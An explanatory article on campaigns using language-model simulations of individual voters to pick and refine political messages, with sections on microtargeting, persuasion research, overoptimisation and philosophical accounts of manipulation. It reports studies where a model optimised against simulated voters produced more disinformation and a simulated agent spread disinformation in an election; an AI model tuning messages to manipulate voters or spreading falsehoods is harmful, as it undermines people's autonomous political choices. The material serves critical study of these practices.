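# Simulating individual voters to tune political messages: persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

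## Voter data, microtargeting and simulated voters

Microtargeting means using data about individuals or very small groups to choose whom to contact and with what message. Political parties in the United States began using it on a national scale in 2004, mainly to decide which doors to knock on and which numbers to call. A campaign can now instruct a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer as a particular voter would, show it draft messages, and use its answers to choose what to send that voter.

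In a hypothetical city council race, a campaign holds a file on a 34-year-old woman who rents her flat, voted in three of the last four elections and once signed a petition against evictions. Staff give these facts to a language model, tell it to respond as she would, and enter ten versions of a message about housing. One promises a cap on rent rises, another promises more building, and a third focuses on families leaving the city. The model responds best to the rent-cap version, so staff text it to her that evening. The campaign sends her neighbour, a 61-year-old homeowner, the version about families.

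The model of the woman is a personal simulation, built from data about one real person and meant to respond as that person would. Some writers call it a digital twin. The campaign could instead have tried its messages on a synthetic population, such as a thousand invented voters whose ages, incomes and party loyalties match the city's statistics. No member of a synthetic population represents a particular real person. The term "simulated voter" covers both personal simulations and members of synthetic populations. Tailoring means giving the woman and her neighbour different messages because of what the campaign knows or predicts about them. Campaigns were doing this long before they had language models.

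### Voter files, scores and message tests

*Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) is an insider account of the older practice of microtargeting. David Nickerson had been "Director of Experiments" in the analytics department of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and Todd Rogers had co-founded an institute that runs experiments for progressive groups. An American campaign database starts from the voter file, each state's official register of voters. It lists names, addresses, usually dates of birth, and which elections each person voted in, but not whom they voted for. Analysts add census figures for the neighbourhood, past results for the precinct, and whatever the campaign has learned directly, such as who gave money, who volunteered and who opens emails about taxes.

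Commercial data are less useful to campaigns than their reputation suggests. Records of magazine subscriptions or car purchases are expensive and cover few people, and most of these variables add nothing to a prediction once the analyst knows a person's past behavior. According to Nickerson and Rogers, current phone numbers are the most valuable information campaigns buy.

The political scientist Eitan Hersh came to a similar view after examining campaign databases and surveying thousands of the people who use them. In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), he showed that campaigns see voters mostly through public records, so they pursue the traits that those records happen to contain. Obama's 2008 campaign could look for young people outside college towns, such as a twenty-year-old in rural Ohio, because nearly every state makes voters' ages public. Educated people and opponents of foreign wars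 also tended to support Obama, but the campaign did not choose whom to call by those traits because no file listed them. Hersh calls the profiles in these databases "perceived voters" and says of them, "They are not people; they are avatars." The description also fits a simulation of an individual voter rather well, and so does its warning that the avatar may not match the person.

Analysts use these records to compute scores for each citizen. A behaviour score estimates the chance that someone will vote or donate. A support score, from 0 to 100, estimates the chance that someone favours the candidate. Analysts obtain it by interviewing a subset of voters and extending the pattern to everybody else. A score of 50 means that about half of the people with this profile support the candidate. It is easy to misread as a sign that a particular voter is undecided, but the woman in the example could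 score 50 and have made up her mind years ago.

Persuadability is harder to score because it concerns the change a message causes, called its treatment effect. Campaigns measure this effect by comparing people randomly assigned to see the message with people randomly assigned not to. Analysts then look for the kinds of people among whom the effect was large, and use those patterns to give everyone on the voter file a responsiveness score.

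Nickerson and Rogers illustrate the value of scoring voters by their responsiveness to a message with a hypothetical state of 8.5 million voters, about the size of Florida's electorate. The message raises support by 2 percentage points on average, which is high for a real campaign. If the campaign can reach only a fifth of the voters and picks them at random, it gains 1,700,000 × 0.02 = 34,000 votes. If the score identifies the fifth who are three times as responsive as the average, the same number of contacts gains 1,700,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 102,000 votes. The message also repels a different fifth of the electorate, and contacting them would lose the campaign 34,000 votes.

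The multipliers are made up. When The Intercept (2015) asked Nickerson whether anyone could quantify the value that big data had added, he answered "no". Whatever the multipliers, the message is the same for every voter in the example, so the whole gain comes from choosing who receives it.

Campaigns choose between messages by running randomized experiments, commonly known as A/B tests. They send version A to one random group and version B to another, then send the better performer to everyone else. The method is sound, but it is slow and coarse. Testing ten versions requires ten groups of real people, each large enough to reveal a difference of a percentage point or two. The result is also an average. No experiment can show how version A affected a particular voter, since she cannot both receive it and not receive it. At best, the analyst learns that people who share her recorded traits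 responded more than others did, and Nickerson and Rogers point out that such traits may be correlated with responsiveness without causing it.

### Personality profiles and Cambridge Analytica

Other research offered a way to fill in what the voter file leaves out. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes (the pages and items they had publicly endorsed), about 170 per person. Many had also taken personality tests. The researchers compressed a table of users and their Likes into 100 dimensions, used regressions on those dimensions to predict each trait, and tested each model on users left out of its fitting.

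The best-known result is that the model told Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases". This means that when the model scored one random Democrat and one random Republican, it gave the Democrat the higher Democratic score 85% of the time. That is easier than correctly labelling each voter in a mixed crowd. Some of the clues were unexpected, such as liking "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the study labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the predictions of sexual orientation had to be based on less obvious tastes.

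For personality, the study compared its predictions with test-retest agreement, a common benchmark in research on simulated people. This is how often people give the same answer when asked again later; for scores on a scale, researchers use the correlation between the two occasions. A prediction can hardly be expected to match people's answers better than their own later answers do. For openness to experience, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43, close to the questionnaire's test-retest correlation of 0.50. For the other personality traits, the predictions reached only about half of the benchmark.

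Later studies have reported similar numbers. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024), found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between predicted and tested scores for the five standard traits. *Toward Psychoinformatics* (2016) notes that a correlation of 0.40 means the prediction and the test share 16% of their variance. Such predictions are useful for sorting millions of people into rough groups, but they are a weak basis for describing any one person.

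Cambridge Analytica, the trading name of a British firm called SCL Elections, became the standard example of psychological manipulation by data after press reports in 2018. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a personality-quiz app that collected Facebook data from some 300,000 users and their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan modelled their personalities from their Likes, and in June 2014 his company contracted to sell the results to SCL, which eventually received data on about 30 million American voters. SCL advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans."

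The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the firm's servers and tried to reconstruct what the firm had done. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the claim of 5,000 data points per person appeared to be an exaggeration. The amount of data varied greatly from person to person, and one nationwide voter file held about 50 items on each. The analysis relied mainly on free, widely used software libraries, and the ICO saw no proprietary technology in it. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Staff doubted the predictions and worried about their leaders' public statements.

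The ICO found poor data practices at the firm that would probably have led to further regulatory action had it kept trading, and it fined Facebook £500,000. It could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, had been used in a specific part of a campaign. It was also investigating how the firm handled personal data, not whether the advertising changed votes. The letter does establish that the firm's system produced scores, including predicted personality traits, and used them to find clusters of similar people at whom a client could aim advertisements, but somebody still had to guess what to say to each cluster.

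### From scores to answers

Researchers had simulated voters by computer before language models were any good, but those voters were sets of numbers. Pilditch and Madsen (2021), in *Targeting Your Preferences*, built an electorate in which each voter holds beliefs on several issues, cares about some more than others, and finds each candidate more or less credible. When a candidate makes contact, the voter updates by Bayes' rule:

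new odds of H = old odds of H × P(Rep | H) / P(Rep | not H)

Here H is the claim that the candidate's position is right, and its odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Rep is the candidate's report that H is true, and the two conditional probabilities depend on how trustworthy and expert the voter takes the candidate to be. A voter who starts with a probability of 0.57 moves to about two in three if they find the candidate fairly credible, and to 0.79 if they find the candidate very credible. A discredited candidate lowers the voter's belief in H. The model can compare strategies for deciding whom to contact and on which issue, but it can't compare wordings, because it treats every message on an issue as the same Rep.

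A language model takes wording as its input and estimates which words are likely to come next. It has learned these likelihoods from an enormous quantity of human writing, in which people of different ages, faiths and politics express themselves differently. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues (2022) used this to simulate survey respondents and voters with GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. They wrote short first-person backstories that gave a person's race, age, ideology, religiosity and other traits, and had the model continue the text with an answer to a survey question or a choice of candidate. In effect, the model completes "I voted for" as someone with that backstory would be likely to.

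Each backstory produces one simulated respondent, and a few thousand backstories in the proportions of a real population produce what Argyle and colleagues called a "silicon sample". The proportions matter because the people who wrote the model's training text are not representative of any electorate. The researcher sets each group's weight by choosing how many backstories describe, say, older rural churchgoers, so the model has to supply only the answers typical of that group. The team compared the results with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The simulated votes corresponded closely to the human ones, though less so among independents, the voters campaigns would most like to understand.

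BYU's 2023 press release about the study, *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?*, already suggested testing slogans and taglines on simulated respondents before a focus group, while the paper itself warned that the technique could be used to manipulate people. Social scientists and marketers quickly adopted it. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) lists uses in psychology, economics, sociology and consumer research. Pollsters have followed, and the New Statesman (2026) called synthetic respondents perhaps the most controversial AI technique in polling.

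Argyle and colleagues reported results for groups and did not claim to simulate any specific individual. A group's simulated answers can be accurate overall even when many of its simulated members are wrong, as long as the errors cancel. Even for group results, simulating people one at a time may not be the best method. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* that their framework for predicting poll responses was cheaper and more accurate than querying simulated individuals.

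Simulating a particular person requires more than demographic data. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes the most thorough attempt so far, in which an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. To simulate one of them, the researchers put the full transcript in the model's instructions and told it to imitate that person. They then compared its survey answers with the person's own. Their benchmark was how well participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The reported accuracy of 85% is a share of that benchmark, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation with this score would match 68% of their original answers.

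The participants had agreed to all this. The woman in the housing example has given no interview, so a campaign that wanted to simulate her would have to rely on her voter file, her petition and whatever else it could gather or buy.

| | Older microtargeting | Synthetic population | Personal simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it predicts** | A person's chance of voting, supporting the candidate or responding to contact | How a group would answer or react | How one real person would answer or react |
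| **Data** | Voter files, census figures, campaign records, surveys and experiments | Population statistics or survey profiles, plus a language model | Records, writings or interviews of that person, plus a language model |
| **Can it test new wording?** | Only by sending the wording to real people | Yes, on invented voters | Yes, on the model of that person |
| **Does the campaign contact real voters?** | Yes, both to run the test and to deliver the message | Not for the test; the chosen message then goes to a real audience | Not for the test; the chosen message then goes to the person it simulated |

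## How a simulated voter is used to choose and revise a message

To simulate a voter, campaign staff gather data about a person and condition a model on it. They write several messages, have the model predict the person's response to each, and rank the messages by predicted response. They then revise the top-ranked messages and test them on the model again. The campaign sends out the message that ranks highest and uses real people's responses to help correct the model before the next round. In the city council race, the woman who rents her flat enters this process only near the end, when she receives the message on her phone. How much the campaign gains depends on how much the messages actually differ and how accurate the predictions are.

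### From a voter's file to a chosen message

Conditioning a model means supplying information that changes its predictions about what someone would say or choose. This information can be limited. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) describes digital twins built from study participants' demographic details and scores on the five standard personality traits. Developers can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on real people's words or reactions. Unlike conditioning on one voter's details, fine-tuning changes how the model simulates everyone.

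Staff can write the candidate messages freely or assemble them from parts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging*, Das, Bearfield and Mueller (2025) assembled theirs from parts, using conjoint analysis from market research. In this method, people choose between pairs of options that differ in several features, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature contributed to the choices. Each message had one of 17 core appeals, a comparison with another county (two versions or none), and a story of success or failure elsewhere (two versions or none), which gave 17 × 3 × 3 = 153 messages. One set of messages urged people to vote for the sake of their county's roads and included facts such as an annual snowfall of 60 inches. Language models played five broad types of person, from a sceptic of government to an enthusiast, and picked the more persuasive message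 in 4,250 of the 11,628 possible pairs.

Simulating one type cost $15.48, compared with $1,200 or more for 400 real participants. Das and colleagues also tested a parallel set of messages about COVID-19 rules on 2,040 people, whose preferences closely matched the simulated ones, but they did not test the voting messages on people. They recommend tailoring messages to personality, but all five types liked the most detailed statistics and the success stories best, so a campaign could send everyone much the same text.

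The simulated woman may rate the rent-cap message highly because she already supports the candidate, in which case sending it changes nothing. To estimate the message's effect, staff need the model to predict her support with and without the message, then take the difference. Asking which of two messages is more persuasive is easier, but it yields an opinion about persuasion rather than an estimate of how much either message would change her support.

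Revision can be as simple as rewriting the top message and ranking again. Petit and Pachot (2025), in *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling*, describe a system that estimates how chosen demographic groups would perceive a text and suggests improvements to its clarity, tone and persuasiveness. Developers can also train the model that writes the messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had a model write two campaign statements from a candidate's biography. Twenty simulated people read both, wrote their thoughts and chose one, and the researchers trained the model on the statement most of them chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' thoughts so that it could learn which parts of a statement had worked.

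After sending a message, the campaign sees clicks, replies, donations and perhaps survey answers, but never how the person voted. As with A/B tests, it can't tell from this data how the message affected one particular voter, so it needs experiments with many people to correct the simulation's predictions. In an example from *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), a language model predicted that phrasing a headline on the website Upworthy as a question would lower its click rate by 0.045 percentage points, but the real drop was about 0.12. Calibrating the predictions against real clicks brought the estimate to between 0.056 and 0.079, depending on the method. Other researchers use simulated responses to reduce the number of human participants an experiment needs. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) calls this more principled than treating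 the predictions as perfect substitutes for people.

### Scoring a message and rehearsing a conversation

A reward model scores a message without simulating a reply. Its developers train it on human responses to earlier messages, and it then scores new ones, sometimes using facts about the recipient. A campaign can score thousands of drafts this way, but it first needs a large record of human responses, and the score does not show a writer what to fix. A simulated voter can object that the rent cap sounds good but the council has no power to impose one. Staff can then rewrite the message to meet that objection, though they cannot be sure the real voter would have raised it.

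Either kind of model has to predict only one reaction to a single text message. A conversation with a canvasser or a chatbot is harder to simulate because each reply affects what comes next, and the simulation has to keep track of what the person now believes. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated target that stores its beliefs explicitly, built as part of a research platform called PersuasionTrace. A Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, connects the claim under debate with a few supporting beliefs. The claim might be that social media are making people stupid, and one supporting belief that short videos reduce attention spans.

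A language model splits each message into separate arguments. For each argument, it marks which beliefs are affected, in which direction, and how much the argument relies on logic, emotion or authority. The program then raises or lowers the probabilities of those beliefs, by an amount that depends partly on how susceptible the target is to that kind of appeal. A language model then writes the target's reply based on the updated beliefs.

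For comparison, the team asked real people to report their belief after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief, and the others changed it considerably early on and then moved partway back. A language model acting as judge rated the Bayesian target's conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80.0 for those of real people and about 64 for those of plain language model targets. But when the team tried to reproduce the outcomes of specific people on one topic, the plain language model was almost as accurate as the Bayesian target, with an average error of 0.145 against 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moore and colleagues treat this comparison as a pilot because the human sample was small.

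*Ψ-Bench* (Psi-Bench; Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persuader does better when it has a profile of the person it is talking to. Ten language models tried to change simulated clients' opinions in debates, improve their outlook in counselling, or get them to agree to everyday requests such as a lift to the airport. Each client's profile covered personality, speaking style and similar traits. For the debates, the researchers reconstructed the profiles from Reddit users' activity and word use. When the persuaders could read the profile, their scores for persuasive effect rose by 18% on average. Deliberately mismatched profiles, tested with two of the models, helped little. One model's average score rose from 4.47 to 4.56 on a nine-point scale, and the other's fell from 4.05 to 3.74.

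One language model played all the clients and also judged the conversations. The profile contains nearly everything that distinguishes one simulated client from another, whereas a voter's file leaves out most of what makes her different from her neighbours. In the human check, five people held 50 conversations with a persuader that also talked to simulations of them. Scores for the paired conversations correlated at 0.45 to 0.50. The same model judged both sets, so the check cannot show whether anybody changed their mind.

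Researchers have also simulated attempts to influence a whole electorate. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) simulated a mayoral race in a fictitious town whose residents posted on a social network and answered repeated surveys. The team wanted a place to test defences against manipulation, so it instructed one resident to spread disinformation for a candidate. The other candidate's lead soon shrank in a town of 20 voters, but a town of 100 behaved much as it did without the instruction. The team ran each setting only once, so chance may explain the difference.

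### What choosing the best prediction gains

Suppose a campaign has n messages whose true effects on support vary with a standard deviation of s percentage points, and its predictions have a correlation of r with those effects. Compared with picking a message at random, sending the one with the highest prediction gains about

gain = e(n) × r × s

Here e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten messages, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The highest of n predictions will be about e(n) standard deviations above the average prediction, and each standard deviation corresponds to r × s points of true effect. Going from 20 messages to 100 therefore raises the gain by only a third, while doubling the accuracy doubles it.

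The formula so far describes one message for everyone. To see what tailoring adds, split the effect of message i on person j into two parts:

effect = a_i + b_ij

The first part, a, is the same for everybody. The second, b, is the person-by-message difference, such as the extra pull that a promise about rents has on this particular tenant. Each part has its own spread (s_a and s_b), and the campaign predicts each with its own accuracy (r_a and r_b). Choosing one message for everyone gains e(n) × r_a × s_a. Choosing separately for each person gains

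e(n) × √(r_a² s_a² + r_b² s_b²)

This assumes that the parts are independent and normally distributed, and that the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that a predicted one-point advantage is, on average, a real one-point advantage.

With 20 messages, s_a = 1 point and r_a = 0.8, the best single message gains 1.87 × 0.8 × 1, or about 1.49 points, over a random one. The first row of the table is a pessimistic case for tailoring, and the last row is an optimistic one. The middle rows change one quantity at a time.

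| Spread of person-by-message differences (s_b) | Accuracy in predicting them (r_b) | Gain from choosing for each person | Added by tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.15 | 1.50 points | 0.007 points |
| 1 point | 0.15 | 1.52 points | 0.03 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.8 | 1.67 points | 0.18 points |
| 1 point | 0.8 | 2.11 points | 0.62 points |

Among a million recipients, tailoring adds about 66 votes in the pessimistic case and 6,200 in the optimistic one. The difference is large because a weak signal about a person seldom changes which message ranks first. When the product of r_b and s_b is small, halving it reduces the benefit of tailoring by about three quarters.

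Tailoring can even reduce a campaign's gain if the campaign takes weak predictions at face value. In the pessimistic case, suppose the model predicts personal differences as large as the real ones, half a point, but its predictions correlate only 0.15 with them. A calibrated forecast would shrink the predicted differences almost to zero. If the campaign ranks messages by the unshrunk predictions, its gain drops to about 1.34 points, 0.15 less than if it sent everyone the same message.

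The accuracies and the spread of personal differences used here are illustrative, but campaigns' own experiments give real values for s_a. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 617 video advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on over 500,000 survey respondents. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects on vote choice was 0.3 points in the 2020 presidential race and 0.5 in that year's other races. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives 1.4 points for 2018. A spread of one point is thus plausible for some elections and high for others. With the presidential figure, the best of 20 messages would gain 0.45 points instead of 1.49.

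These are effects on people who have just watched an ad in a survey. For the 2020 races below the presidency, the researchers estimated that effects in the field were about a hundredth as large. If the effects on the million recipients shrank by the same factor, tailoring would add less than one vote in the pessimistic case and about 62 in the optimistic one.

Hewitt and colleagues found that familiar theories about tone, messengers and emotional appeals did little to identify the better ads, and that features that seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020. In their simulations, a Senate campaign did best by spending 10 to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative ads. Testing ads on a simulated voter would cost much less, so a campaign could try far more messages if the predictions were accurate enough.

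### Why the winning message disappoints

The message with the highest prediction usually does worse than predicted, because picking the highest favours messages that were overestimated as well as messages that are good. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

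The campaign will also overestimate the best of the 20 messages. If each prediction is the true effect plus random error, and the correlation between predictions and effects is 0.8, the winner's predicted advantage averages 2.33 points, while its real advantage averages 1.49. Choosing the winner is still sensible. To correct the overestimate, the campaign can multiply the predicted advantage by the square of the correlation, here 0.64, or measure the winner again on new people.

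The model's errors become a more serious problem when a writer revises a message repeatedly. They may be more or less random across 20 ordinary drafts, but a writer who keeps changing the text to raise the predicted response will eventually find wordings that score well because of the model's particular errors. Machine-learning researchers call this overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the range in which raising the predicted score lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a reward model eventually worsens results on the real objective, both when a system picks the best of many outputs and when it trains on the scores.

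PersuasionTrace gives an example of such a mistake. It tested six persuaders, one of which only repeated, each turn, that the proposition was true or false. On a question about internet censorship, this repetition moved a plain language-model target by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than 0.01. Across all the topics, the repeater ranked first or second on the two kinds of language-model target and last on the Bayesian one. A campaign that revised its messages against the plain targets could easily end up with a slogan that scored very high.

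Overoptimisation also occurs outside persuasion. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained an AI assistant against a language model told to play a user. The assistant earned higher scores with this simulated user, but in a study with 283 people it beat its untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, the resulting assistant won 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user did not help unless it had been fine-tuned. A campaign whose simulated voter is an ordinary chatbot with a voter's file in its instructions could have the same problem.

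Gains from training a model against a simulated audience sometimes carry over to people. In the sales version of their experiment, El and Zou found that human participants preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, about the same margin as among simulated customers. They did not test the election version on people. In that version's simulated contests, the more successful of two trained models beat its untrained version 54.9% of the time, and the share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4% after training. The simulated voters saw the statements without the candidate's biography, so they had little chance of noticing an invented fact.

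A more varied simulator is harder to exploit. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an AI agent trained with a highly predictable simulated user kept improving its training score while its real competence declined, and that making the user's replies more random prevented this. Developers can also check a message on a second simulator that wasn't used to revise it. Suh and colleagues found that such a check exposed the same weakness as their human study. But the second simulator may share the first one's biases, and *MIMESIS* (2026) warns that this can happen even with models from different families. Testing on real respondents is therefore more important for a campaign that has revised a message a hundred times than for one that has only picked the best of 20 drafts.

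## The view that tuning messages to a simulated person is manipulation

A campaign that keeps revising a message against a simulated voter ends up with the wording that gets the strongest response from the model. Critics call this manipulation, meaning influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. They think the campaign has interfered with how an individual voter makes up her mind, and that this is wrong even if the message is true and the candidate is good. To defend that view, they need to explain what making up one's own mind involves and which influences undermine it. Most of the philosophical work is about older microtargeting or manipulation in general, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover simulated voters.

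### Governing one's own choices

Autonomy means governing your own choices by reasons and values you can recognise as your own. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life, since nobody chooses free of other people's influence. He sets three conditions for autonomy: the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence. Coercion and manipulation both take away independence by subjecting one person's will to another's. Coercion does this by removing options, while manipulation leaves the options in place and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). The woman who rents her flat can still vote for anyone after reading the campaign's text, so if the campaign has wronged her in Raz's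 sense, it did so by affecting how she decided.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting that desire to move one to act. An addict may want a drug but wish the craving did not control what they do. On Frankfurt's account, people act of their own free will when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin similarly based autonomy on the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them. He also required "procedural independence", meaning that manipulation or deception must not have produced the reflection itself. Without this requirement, a campaign could make a voter fearful and also make her approve of her fear, and the theory would still count her as self-governing.

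The woman in the housing example once signed a petition against evictions and would probably be content for her worry about rent to decide her vote, which satisfies Frankfurt's condition. She might still lack independence as Raz or Dworkin understands it, but both list manipulation among the things that destroy independence. Critics therefore need a separate account of manipulation, because defining it as whatever destroys independence would be circular.

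### What makes an influence manipulative

One common suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, because viewers would buy a drink without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this suggestion is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, it excludes guilt trips and peer pressure, because the target of a guilt trip does think about what to do. If it covers every influence that works by something other than reasons, it includes dressing smartly for an interview. Some recent accounts define manipulation by damage to reasoning instead. Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons and intentionally makes it fall short.

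Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The target is unaware of the influence and cannot easily become aware of it, because it undermines assumptions that are usually reliable. Manipulators typically find and exploit a weakness in how the person decides, such as guilt or insecurity. The definition requires only that the influence be hidden, but close targeting makes manipulation more worrying.

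Susser and colleagues illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who openly tempt this person with fine martinis are not manipulating them. Other friends, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person reads them, decides not to drink, and agrees that this is the better choice. Susser and colleagues think the second group did manipulate the person, because they influenced the decision secretly.

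Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. People call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are usually obvious to their targets. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knowingly gives in to a guilt trip either could not resist, which makes the guilt trip coercion, or acted on a bad reason.

This worry about hidden influence applies to what Karen Yeung (2017) calls a "hypernudge." An ordinary nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, and it is the same for everyone. A hypernudge uses data to fit the presentation to each individual and keeps adjusting it. Susser and colleagues report that the adjustments draw on patterns across the whole population as well as on data about that person. A website that hypernudges learns from how its visitors respond, so they see the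 versions that fail to move them. A campaign that simulates a voter can do much of the adjusting on the simulation, before the voter sees any message.

Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, argued in a 1996 paper that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Attention can also be faulty, if someone dwells on a point that matters little to the choice. Noggle's 2025 account defines manipulation more broadly, as getting someone to make a mistake. It also covers pressuring people into acting against their own better judgement, as when someone gives in to nagging.

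On Klenk's own account, honest persuaders choose a method of influence because it shows the other person reasons to think, feel or act in a certain way, while manipulators choose theirs without caring whether it does. For example, someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to chooses the story for what it signals and doesn't much mind whether it gives anyone a reason to believe it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk explains that he used to call this indifference "carelessness", but the word suggested laziness, and a schemer may plan with great care.

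Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree and thinks the idea of operating a person like a mechanism is central to it. A campaign that tries inputs on a working model of a voter until the model gives the desired output comes very close to that idea. But Cohen also thinks that manipulation is often harmless and eases everyday social life, so the resemblance doesn't show that the campaign acts wrongly.

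### The argument in steps

The strongest case against tuning messages to a simulated person combines Susser and colleagues' concern about hidden influence with Klenk's about indifference:

1. A voter governs her own choice only if she can weigh the influences on it by her own reasons and values.
2. To weigh a message, she needs a roughly correct idea of why someone sent it to her.
3. The campaign picks the message that a model predicts will move her most, whether or not it gives her a good reason.
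4. The campaign can try any number of messages on the model, while she sees one message and not how the campaign chose it.
5. So the campaign deliberately steers her choice by an influence that she cannot weigh for what it is.
6. Steering someone's choice in this way is manipulation, and manipulation is wrong unless something weightier justifies it.
7. So tuning a message to a simulation of her is wrong unless something weightier justifies it.

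The exception for weightier considerations exists because few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A campaign might likewise argue that a good election result justifies its methods, but its opponents could make the same argument for their own methods.

The third premise also applies to much older campaigning, since A/B tests pick the version with the largest effect, whatever produces it. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one." One objection to the second premise is that all speakers adapt to their audience, usually without announcing it.

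A personal simulation mainly strengthens the fourth premise. If a canvasser tried flattery, then guilt, then fear on the same doorstep, the voter would notice what the canvasser was doing by the third attempt and could shut the door. In an A/B test, the failed versions reach real people, who can complain about them or show them to a journalist. When a campaign tests its messages on a simulation, the voter never sees the failed versions.

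Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, describe this kind of message testing on a simulated user. They argue that even the best orator or propagandist could not have had detailed, current information about each listener's private life. Their main example is Cicero, Meta's AI agent for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. Cicero plans its moves and writes messages to the other players to support the plan. Chaudhary and Penn also note that simulations of people are error-prone, and say they are concerned because the method is cheap and easy to scale.

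Testing unlimited drafts on a simulated voter helps a campaign less than one might expect, because extra drafts add little and endless revision ends up fitting the message to the model's errors. The real voter is equally unaware of how the campaign chose the message whether the model is good or bad, but the campaign gains more control over her choice the more closely the model resembles her.

### Using a voter as a mere means

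Jongepier and Wieland reach a similar conclusion without claiming that the campaign damages anyone's autonomy. Their chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* starts from Kant's example of a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep, and so uses the lender merely as a means. Following the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, they take this to mean that he doesn't make his use of the lender conditional on the lender's genuine consent.

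A firm can still use a person as a mere means when that person actually consents. Jongepier and Wieland imagine a firm that profiles people's moral principles to get a fascist elected. One man, Frank, learns of the plan and freely agrees to it. The firm still uses him as a mere means, because it would have profiled him whether or not he agreed.

The consent that matters for a political party is the voter's willingness to give it her vote. A party that respects this doesn't pressure or trick her, because it wants her vote to be her own political choice. Jongepier and Wieland think that microtargeting usually involves trickery, even when each message is true. A politician might tell Alice, who dislikes immigration, about a plan to reduce it, and tell Bob about a plan to fight discrimination against immigrants. Both plans may be real, but both voters get a false impression of the politician's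 priorities.

This objection applies to only some uses of simulation, because it depends on how a campaign's messages to different voters compare. If the campaign tells one voter that its top priority is a rent cap and tells her neighbour that its top priority is keeping families in the city, it has misled at least one of them. But a campaign with settled priorities could use simulations to find the clearest way to explain them to each voter. Jongepier and Wieland accept that such microtargeting could be respectful, but they think it is so unlikely in practice that a ban may be reasonable.

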